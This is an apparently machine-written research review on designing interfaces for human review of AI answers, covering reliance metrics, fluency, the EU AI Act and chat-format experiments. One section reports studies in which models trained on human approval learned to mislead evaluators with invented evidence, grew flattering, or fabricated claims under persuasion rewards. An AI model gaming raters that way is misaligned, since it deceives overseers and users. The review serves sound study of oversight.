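# Interface Design for Human Review of AI Answers: Fluent Errors, Uncertainty and Disagreement

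## What effective human review of AI answers means

Human review of AI answers means that a person reads an AI system's output and decides whether to accept, correct or reject it. The reviewer may be a radiologist looking at a scan that software has flagged or someone at home asking a chatbot about a rash. Companies and governments rely on such review as a safeguard, assuming that people will catch the mistakes machines make. Much of the early research concerned cockpit automation and decision aids, which typically gave users a warning, a label or a score. People now encounter AI mostly as prose in a chat window, where a wrong answer reads much like a right one and people readily believe it. Designers have responded with interfaces that display the model's confidence, its sources or a second opinion, or that make the reviewer stop and check. Whether any of these works depends on what counts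 as good review. The obvious measure is the share of correct decisions, but it can rise even when people catch no more errors than before.

### One question, three kinds of doubt

In an invented example, a council member asks an AI assistant whether the city should cut the speed limit on a street from 50 to 30 km/h. The assistant answers yes and makes three claims in support: the lower limit would prevent about six injuries a year, traffic would not move to nearby streets, and the added safety is worth the longer journeys. The three claims look alike on the screen, but a reviewer has a different reason to doubt each one.

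How many injuries the change would avoid is a factual question, but the answer is uncertain. A single street has few injuries in a year, so the count varies by chance, and the model's figure may come from a different kind of road. Better data would reduce the uncertainty. Until then, an honest answer would give a range.

In this invented case, some studies found that drivers moved to side streets after a speed limit was lowered, and others found that they did not. Such disagreement is often a reason to be uncertain, but a claim can also be uncertain when every source agrees, because all of them may rest on thin data. An AI answer may also present one side of a live dispute with complete assurance, in which case the reviewer never learns that the dispute exists.

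The last ground contains a value conflict, meaning a disagreement about what matters that would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Two council members can agree on the injury figure and the traffic forecast and still vote differently, because one of them would accept more travel time for each injury avoided. More data will not settle their disagreement. Attaching a probability to it doesn't make much sense either, because "80% confident that the city should lower the limit" mixes doubt about the facts with a choice about priorities, and the reader cannot separate the two.

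The distinction also matters for measurement, because a reviewer can be right or wrong to accept the injury figure, but there is no equally clear standard for accepting the trade-off. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that uncritical agreement is harder to detect, and may matter more, when there is no benchmark for a correct answer, as with ethical judgments or life choices. With the trade-off, the council member's mistake would be to adopt somebody else's priorities without noticing that the answer contained any.

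### Reliance, and what it leaves out

Researchers have fairly settled terms for how people rely on AI claims that can be right or wrong. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. If the council member repeats the assistant's reassurance at a meeting that traffic won't flood the side streets, and it would, she has overrelied. If the reassurance is sound and she strikes it out, she has underrelied.

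All of these terms describe behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is an act while trust is an attitude, and that the two are only loosely linked, because people also rely on a system to save time or effort. A council member who distrusts the assistant but pastes in its wrong answer because the meeting starts in five minutes has still overrelied on it. Automation bias, by contrast, is a tendency to lean on automated output instead of checking it oneself. It is one of several explanations for overreliance, and a single accepted error is not enough to establish it.

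These definitions assume that someone knows the right answer and that each output is wholly right or wholly wrong. Passi and colleagues doubt that either assumption holds for generative AI. The speed-limit answer, for example, could be right about injuries and wrong about traffic. They prefer Fok and Weld's definition, which judges the reviewer's strategy rather than the outcome: relying on an AI is appropriate when the reviewer should expect it to do better than they would. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, deferring to the AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

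That seems the fairer way to decide whether to blame a reviewer. It is less useful for judging an interface, because a person who accepts everything from a stronger AI gets a perfect score whatever the display shows. A design meant to help people catch errors should be judged by whether they treat right and wrong answers differently. For a long answer, that probably means scoring each claim separately.

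Discrimination is the rate at which a reviewer accepts right answers minus the rate at which they accept wrong ones. A reviewer who accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has a discrimination of 40 percentage points, while one who accepts 90% of both has zero, even if they feel they are being careful.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

Suppose an AI gets 75 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always produces the right one. A reviewer who accepts 80% of the AI's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones keeps 60 of the 75 right answers and overrides 5 of the 25 wrong ones, for 65 correct decisions. Raising both acceptance rates to 90% increases the total to 70 (67.5 plus 2.5).

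| Reviewer's behaviour | Correct decisions out of 100 | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 80% of right and wrong answers | 65 | 0 |
| Accepts 90% of right and wrong answers | 70 | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 75 | 0 |
| Accepts 90% of right answers, overrides half the wrong ones | 80 | 40 |

Moving from the first row to the second adds five correct decisions but does not improve the reviewer's ability to spot mistakes. If the AI is right with probability $p$ and the reviewer accepts a share $a$ of right answers and $b$ of wrong ones, accuracy is $pa + (1-p)(1-b)$ and discrimination is $a-b$. When $a=b=r$ and $p=0.75$, accuracy is $0.25 + 0.5r$, so each ten-point rise in blind acceptance adds five correct decisions per hundred answers. Anything that makes an answer more persuasive will therefore look like an improvement whenever the AI is right more than half the time, so a rise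 in accuracy alone does not show that an interface helped anyone catch errors.

Whether a reviewer does better than the AI working alone depends on the AI's accuracy as well as the reviewer's discrimination. The reviewer has to fix more wrong answers than they spoil right ones. If the AI gives three right answers for every wrong one, they must override wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones. The reviewer in the last row overrides them at five times the rate (50% against 10%), and so gets five more decisions right in every 100 than by accepting everything. The required ratio rises with the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 95 times in 100, the ratio must exceed 19, and the same reviewer, with the same discrimination, would get 88 decisions right, seven fewer than by accepting everything.

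An experiment with real participants produced results very close to the first two rows. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from the language model GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right for exactly 75% of them. The simplest interface showed a single verdict. The most detailed one added one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the technical specifications, with an explanation for each verdict.

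Correct decisions rose from 61.8% with the plain interface to 66.9% with the full one. Participants accepted more of the right advice (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4%, down from 43.8%). Discrimination, the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, therefore barely changed, from 11.6 to 12.8 points. The fall in overriding was too small to distinguish from chance in a test across all the interface versions, so it is safer to conclude that error-catching did not improve than that it got worse. Across the whole experiment, people overrode right advice on 20.8% of trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, so an override was about twice as likely to create an error as to remove one. Accepting all the advice would have made 75% of decisions correct, more than participants achieved with either interface.

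### What 106 experiments found

Reviewers have done worse than the AI they were reviewing on many tasks besides pricing used cars. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), where 0.2 conventionally counts as small.

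The same experiments also showed that people with AI did better than people without it, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. That figure showed signs of publication bias, unlike the first, so the benefit may be somewhat overstated. This comparison matters when law or ethics requires a person to decide. If the AI could act alone, the relevant comparison is between AI with a reviewer and AI alone, and there the benefit is unclear. The combination did better by 0.30 on average, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out no gain. Accuracy also doesn't reflect how serious each error is. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in radiology or bail decisions, a reviewer may be worth having for the rare, very serious errors alone.

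Most of the systems in these experiments were not chat assistants. Of the 370 results, 336 came from tasks in which participants chose among fixed options or gave a number, and only 34 came from open-ended work such as writing. Deep-learning models supplied the advice for 198 results, and simpler statistical models supplied it for most of the others. For 65 results, researchers simulated the AI, a method called "Wizard of Oz". The average therefore provides little direct evidence about someone reading four paragraphs of advice on a speed limit.

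The pattern behind the average probably does carry over. Where people were better than the AI at the task, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy, 73%, on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own score. In identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, though much must also depend on how often people are right where the AI is wrong. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, which suggests that there are now more tasks where the combination does worse than the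 AI alone.

Two features that designers often add, a statement of the AI's confidence and an explanation of its output, made no significant difference on average. The analysis's suggestion that researchers give these features less attention goes further than the evidence supports, since results varied enormously between experiments and well-made displays were grouped with poor ones. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, people and AI together did better than either alone in 140 of 315 results.

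Evidence also suggests that people and AI often have the knowledge needed for better joint decisions. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports well-documented gains when a statistical procedure combines human and AI judgments made independently. It is much less clear under what conditions gains appear when the human reads the AI's output first. Some of the potential gain therefore seems to be lost when an interface presents an answer to a person.

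### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets human oversight rules for "high-risk" systems, a legal class that includes remote biometric identification and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers must design these systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For some biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

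The article also names automation bias, requiring that overseers be able to remain aware that people may rely on a system's output out of habit or too heavily. This awareness does not ensure that reviewers catch errors, since someone who knows all about automation bias could still accept 80% of everything they review. The clause does not mention underreliance, although participants with the plain interface in the used-car experiment went wrong more often by rejecting right advice (24.2% of trials) than by accepting wrong advice (14.1%). *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

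None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The wording of Article 14 did not change, but for some regulated products a new provision allows limits on the oversight requirements where sector rules protect people at least as well (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the amending law, 2026).

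Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies had by then published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Article 14 itself sets no test for "effectively", such as a minimum share of wrong outputs that reviewers must catch. Even after 2028, the article would probably not cover a council member who asks an ordinary chat assistant the speed-limit question, because its duties apply only to high-risk systems.

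## Why people accept fluent wrong answers

The usual explanation for why reviewers accept wrong AI answers is that readers take ease of reading as a sign of truth, AI models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and checking an answer takes more effort than accepting it. If all of this is true, reviewers will accept many wrong answers without seeing a reason to stop. Experiments published in 2026 support this conclusion, since people in them accepted wrong AI answers at very high rates, but the experiments provide much less evidence that fluency was the cause.

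### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easily a person takes in information. A clear typeface increases it, and so does having come across the same claim before. The theory is that people notice the ease but not its source, and take it as a sign that the claim is true.

In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Participants judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones significantly more often. Colour has no bearing on whether these statements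 are true, so ease of reading probably explains the difference. The effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement has a larger effect, which Dechêne and colleagues put at 0.49 standard deviations when they pooled 70 studies in 2010.

People can also unlearn the association between fluency and truth. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, taught participants to associate fluency with falseness, and found this harder when the fluency came from repetition than from colour contrast. Someone might therefore come to distrust polished AI prose, but only if they kept discovering errors in it.

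Making text harder to read might make people think about it more carefully. Alter and colleagues reported in 2007 that people relied less on mental shortcuts, and reasoned better about logic problems, when the text was in a degraded font or they were made to furrow their brows. They described the feeling of difficulty as an alarm that sets off analytical thinking. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency*, a reply in the dispute that followed, distinguishes how easily a person can read a problem from how easily an answer comes to mind, and argues that the two affect reasoning differently.

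That distinction matters for chat assistants because they show right and wrong answers in the same type, so legibility cannot favour one over the other. However, an assistant gives the reader a complete answer before they have searched for one, which seems closer to an answer coming easily to mind. None of these experiments involved AI prose, and applying findings about the colour of a four-word sentence to the style of an answer several paragraphs long takes a fair amount of extrapolation.

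### Wrong answers written as well as right ones

Ibrahim and colleagues note that models present fabricated content as fact, in the same fluent and often confident language they use for everything else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) give good examples in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked Step 3.5 Flash, a language model from StepFun, six questions about visual details in films and kept three of its answers to each.

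The model gave different answers on different occasions when asked which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*: a boar, a crocodile and a wolf. Each answer came with supporting detail, such as the claim that a crocodile suited the film's Egyptian setting. The researchers' answer is a sea monster or a griffin. When asked about a character's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams*, the model produced a monkey, a falcon and a dove "symbolizing peace and hope". The pet is a cat. A user who saw all the answers to either question could tell that they can't all be right, but users normally see only one, and its wording gives no sign that it is wrong.

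### What training on approval rewards

Training may also make wrong answers more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and they then adjust the first model so that its answers score well. The ratings record what looked right to someone with limited time. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that a share $p$ of answers is right, and that raters approve a share $a$ of right answers and $b$ of wrong ones. The overall approval rate is

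$$pa + (1-p)b.$$

Training can raise this figure by making more answers right, or by making raters approve more of the wrong ones. Turning a wrong answer into a right one raises its chance of approval by only $a-b$, the raters' discrimination. If raters can't tell right from wrong at all, $a-b$ is zero, and training can raise the figure only by making answers more convincing.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then judged 250 outputs from before the training and 250 from after. The 35 people judging story answers had three minutes to check each answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments). Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to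 run it. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, while correctness barely changed. Among wrong answers about stories, the share that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. Among wrong programs, it rose by 18 points.

The trained models gave selective or invented evidence for wrong answers. In programming, their outputs became less readable and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. Evidently an output can be convincing without being easy to read, and errors in a dense program can go unnoticed because reviewers don't want to work through it.

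The study no longer looks like good evidence about standard training, though it was widely taken as such. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the reward model in the story task never received the story. It could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. In about 86–88% of examples, the model being trained also received too little of the story to settle the question. In the formula, this setup pushed $a-b$ towards zero and left persuasion as almost the only thing to learn.

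When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the effect disappeared. They reran one of the three setups and did not repeat the human judgments. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters can't read everything either. That is a fair point about raters, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should lack the story. The human results still show that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained to sound right, but they are little evidence of how far ordinary training produces such a model.

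Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive exists, and later work has found signs of it elsewhere. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but it also increased misleading language. On a test of political neutrality, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%. Rewarding persuasion directly has a much larger effect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models trained solely to shift a listener's belief. With stubborn listeners on one test set, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. No sensible developer would train an assistant on that reward alone, so the result is best read as showing where the incentive leads when nothing opposes it. Approval can favour flattery as well as false evidence.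 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

### The effort of checking

A council member needs only a second to accept an assistant's claim that a lower speed limit would prevent six injuries a year, but checking it means finding the street's accident records and a study of comparable roads. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people have limited time and attention, and tend to fall back on a model's output when a task requires more than they can process.

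The trade-off can be written down. If $p$ is the chance that an answer is right, $d$ the chance that a check would expose an error, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong answer and $c$ the cost of checking, then a check is worth making when

$$(1-p)\,d\,L > c.$$

For a piece of film trivia, $L$ is close to zero and almost no check is worth the trouble. The effort of checking therefore explains well why people don't verify such answers. Effort explains less well why they adopt them, because typing "I don't know" is no harder than copying a wrong answer. The option to decline is therefore useful to study.

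### The "I don't know" experiments

Marcoccia and colleagues gave 3,132 people the six film questions in five experiments and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that online text was unlikely to mention, such as the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, so that the AI would answer incorrectly. Only some participants could consult the AI.

In Study 1a, participants asked the live model the questions. It failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the later studies used its stored answers. Studies 2 to 4 also varied the stakes. Half the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. In Study 3, they saw a reminder of this before every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as search summaries often do.

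| Study | Participants | Declined, without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI | 314 | 36% → 6% | not reported |
| 1b: stored answers | 310 | 44% → 3% | not reported |
| 2: no stakes | 812 in all | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2: stakes | | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3: no stakes | 843 in all | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3: stakes, with reminders | | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
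| 4: no stakes, answer shown automatically | 853 in all | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4: stakes, answer shown automatically | | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

People who used the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so its advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as filling in blanks. In Study 2 without stakes, the share of wrong answers rose from 55% to 89%, and average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100.

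Money made people somewhat more careful. They consulted the AI on fewer of the six questions (4.9 instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3), and those with access to it got more answers right in all three studies. Those with the AI also declined to answer more often in Studies 3 and 4, though not in Study 2. But the gap in declining between people with and without the AI barely changed, and confidence with the AI was still 73.5 when money was at stake. Under the payment rule, the averages in Study 2 imply a loss of about 38 cents over the six questions with the AI and 7 cents without it, while declining all six would have cost nothing.

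The scoring key gives a rough idea of how much participants copied. The paper describes the stored answers as incorrect, but one of the 18, that the turtle in *Momo* is green, counted as acceptable. Another, about white football shirts with blue trim, would have earned credit if a participant typed only "white". Someone who copied every answer would therefore have scored between 6% and 11%. Without stakes, participants with the AI scored between 7% and 11%.

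The headline numbers from these experiments apply more narrowly than they appear to. The researchers used a weak model and picked questions to make it fail. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also got the question about the character's vehicle wrong, but they often answered the other five correctly. Because nearly all the advice was wrong, the experiments show how often people followed bad advice but provide no comparable figure for good advice, so they can't measure how well people tell good advice from bad. Marcoccia and colleagues also didn't record whether people who rejected the AI's answer had looked it up elsewhere.

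The five studies also don't show why people accepted the wrong answers. People may have trusted the AI, the presence of any answer may have made it seem easier to commit to one, or the answer's fluency may have suppressed doubt that would have made them pause. None of the studies kept the wrong answer the same while varying how well it read, which an experiment would have to do to tell these explanations apart.

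### "Cognitive surrender"

An experiment that mixes right and wrong advice can measure how well people tell the two apart. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 1,372 people in the combined data. They used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

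Shaw and Nave gave people puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer, and let some of them consult an assistant built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation. In Study 1, people without the assistant got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, even though they opened the chat on only about half of the puzzles. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out.

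The table gives the rate at which people followed the assistant once they had consulted it.

| Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Study 3, no rewards or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
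| Study 3, rewards and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

In ordinary conditions, people barely distinguished right advice from wrong. The time limit in Study 2 may have made this worse, but the difference between the two conditions was too small to rule out chance. Access to the assistant raised people's confidence from 65.3% to 77.0% in Study 1, and in Study 3 their confidence was about the same whether the assistant had been right or wrong. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

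Only the last row is encouraging. Participants in that condition earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They followed more of the good advice and much less of the bad. The design doesn't show whether the money or the feedback caused the improvement. In the film experiments, small payments without any mention of feedback changed behaviour only modestly, so my guess is the feedback, but the tasks are too different for a firm comparison.

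The figures for surrender are probably too high, because the assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give unaided. Participants without the assistant got more than half the puzzles wrong, so some of those who followed bad advice would have made the same mistake alone. The bad advice lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, which is less harm than a follow rate of 80% suggests.

### When deferring makes sense

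These participants may well have been behaving sensibly. Marcoccia and colleagues write that following AI advice is usually rational, and Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational". The figures from Study 1 support this view. If the assistant is right with probability $q$, people with access to it should get $31.5 + 39.5q$ per cent of puzzles right, which beats the unaided 45.8% whenever $q$ is above about 0.36. The assistant was right half the time, so access to it raised average accuracy to about 51%, despite the errors people missed.

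Participants in the film experiments may also have been delegating sensibly. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't explain their results, because the advice was nearly always wrong, but participants presumably didn't know that someone had picked the questions to defeat the AI. A person whose own chatbot is usually right about films has reason to expect a right answer. For most of these questions, confidence of 76 out of 100 would not be absurd if the answer came from one of the newer models.

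Deferring to the AI works best when it is more accurate than the reader, the reader can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, all errors are about equally harmful, and the reader has to give some answer. Outside experiments, the reader can often decline to answer. If a right answer gains $g$ and a wrong one loses $l$, answering beats declining only when the chance of being right exceeds $l/(g+l)$. That threshold is 50% under the film payment rule, but 90% if a wrong answer loses nine times as much as a right one gains. If the AI is more accurate than the council member but its chance of being right is still below the threshold, she should tell the meeting that the number of injuries is unknown.

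A good average also hides the questions a model answers badly. The newer models could correctly say that Asenath has a cat but not what Monica drives. A reader who defers because the model is usually right needs a way to recognise obscure questions, and the answer's style doesn't provide one. Reviewers who sensibly defer every time also produce the same decisions as the AI alone, so an organisation that employs them as a safeguard gets no protection against the AI's errors.

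Better models make fewer errors, but each error may be less likely to be caught. By the inequality above, when accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, the expected benefit of checking an answer falls to a tenth of what it was. Suppose a reader responds by checking one answer in 20 instead of one in two, and that every check works. Out of 1,000 answers, the 90% accurate assistant makes 100 errors, and 50 get through. The 99% accurate assistant makes ten, and nine or ten get through. The reader is much better off overall but now catches about 5% of errors instead of half, which matters a great deal if one of the ten concerns a drug dose.

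The errors that remain may also look more plausible. Step 3.5 Flash answered that the actress Monica Bellucci drove an Alfa Romeo in a film whose lead is Paola Cortellesi, a mistake that anyone who has seen the film would spot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered that the car was a 2016 Toyota Auris and named the Internet Movie Car Database as its source, but the car is a 2008 Toyota Aygo. No one has yet tested whether people accept wrong answers as readily from an assistant that is usually right, as Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge. Shaw and Nave's remedy would probably be weaker with such an assistant. Half of their assistant's answers were wrong, so feedback soon showed people that it was unreliable, whereas feedback on an assistant that errs once in a hundred answers would mostly teach people to accept what it says.

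## How the chat format affects checking

Fluent prose can mislead in any format, but four features of chat may make its errors harder to catch. The model answers in a conversational manner, which experiments have found makes false statements more believable. It gives a single finished reply without showing the others it could have given, and experiments have found that people tend to stop at a single answer. Because the user speaks every other turn, the model usually has an opinion to agree with, and experiments have found that people trust a model more when it takes their side. Earlier replies also scroll out of sight as the thread grows, though the idea that this hides errors rests mainly on argument.

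### A partner that sounds human

To isolate the effect of conversation, an experiment must keep the information the same and change its form. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) gave 405 people four short health texts in Polish. Each person saw all four in the same format, either as online articles, ChatGPT conversations or discussion forum posts. Two of the texts were true, including one explaining that vitamin C does not prevent infections. The two false texts promoted urine therapy and claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication.

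People generally rated the true texts as more credible than the false ones. But they found the false texts more credible as a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post than as an article, even though the ChatGPT format had no overall advantage over the article. The conversational formats therefore seem to have made true and false texts harder to tell apart, which is worse than making all the texts slightly more believable. The forum posts involved no AI, so the conversational form is a more likely cause than any special trust in AI. However, the study used only four texts, and most participants were students.

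In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar found that people judged false information more credible when a chatbot was more conversational. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and got back false information in either a more or a less conversational style. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that one of the claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that people normally think of machines as mechanical and incapable of judgement, and that a conversational style keeps this thought from coming to mind.

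The same experiment tested a remedy. Some participants had no way to verify the answer, and some saw only a small icon warning that it might be wrong. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. Some of them had to press it before going on, and nearly half of those who had a choice pressed it. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button. Those who chose to press it may have been doubtful already, so the check itself probably doesn't account for all of their lower trust. Every answer in the experiment was false, so the results can't show whether the button helps people tell true answers from false ones or just makes them suspicious.

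Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could look up anything, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. About half used a chatbot with a warm style, and the rest used a neutral one. People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's.

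Whether people checked depended mainly on views they already held, such as how far they trusted chatbots in general. The answer in front of them mattered much less, and warmth was not the deciding factor. Some people checked every answer and others checked none, and neither habit directs attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. Participants had little reason to be careful because they earned 10 pence for each question they answered, right or wrong, but people at home often have no more reason to be.

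None of these experiments required more than one exchange with the chatbot. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, participants only read or listened to what appeared to be someone else's conversation with it, yet they found the information more credible than static text. The researchers expect a stronger effect in real use, because the sense of another presence explained part of the result. That is plausible, but a long conversation also gives people more chances to see the chatbot make a mistake.

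### The same explanations as a conversation

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), a study at Delft University of Technology, compared a chat with a dashboard. "XAI" stands for explainable AI, methods that try to show why a system reached its result. The 306 participants judged ten loan applications. They first decided on each one without the AI, then could change their decision after seeing its advice, which was right 70% of the time.

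One group saw the advice without explanations. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, such as which details of the application most affected the advice and what change would have reversed it. A third got the same explanations through a scripted chat, choosing questions with buttons. A fourth used a similar chat that also steered them towards the reasons they had given for their own decision. The fifth group could type any question to an assistant built on GPT-4, which fetched the explanations and put them into prose.

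| Interface | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | Correct decisions | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 |
| Scripted chat about the user's own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 |
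| GPT-4 chat | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 |

All four explanation interfaces made people more likely to follow the AI and less likely to keep a right answer against its advice. Moving the explanations from a dashboard to a scripted chat did not significantly change either tendency. However, people using the GPT-4 chat kept their right answers significantly less often than people using the dashboard, and they were no better at taking good advice. The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, and every group did worse than the AI alone.

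These results suggest that conversation itself added little overreliance, and that overreliance rose more with a language model's free-flowing prose. The evidence is thin. The AI was wrong in only three of the ten cases, so each person's score for resisting bad advice was based on at most three decisions. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up that was not in their preregistered plan.

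He and colleagues attribute this to an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand how something works better than they do. The GPT-4 group did have the worst grasp of what the AI was relying on, as measured by comparing the details participants ranked as important with those that actually drove its advice. But the group's trust ratings were no higher than the dashboard group's, and if anything slightly lower, which fits the explanation less well. Laziness isn't a good explanation either, since these participants spent an average of 62 minutes on the task, nearly three times as long as people who saw no explanations.

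### One finished answer

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. Step 3.5 Flash, for example, named three different animals on the bow of one ship. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Swoopes and colleagues on how the usual chat design hides this variation, which makes it hard to judge how far to trust a reply. A list of search results, by contrast, shows several sources together, so a reader may notice that they disagree.

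Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) studied single answers apart from conversation in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. They built a search tool on GPT-3.5 that replied in prose but could not hold a conversation, and compared it with an ordinary search engine. Ninety people used one or the other to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business, based on cargo space relative to length. The first four pairs were easy for the model. The fifth included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, whose cargo space the model tended to understate because it gave the figure with the rear seats up.

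On the easy pairs, people with the AI tool chose correctly about 95% of the time and those with the search engine about 92%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI tool cut the average time per decision from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. On the fifth pair, 93% of the search engine users chose correctly, but only 47% of the AI users did.

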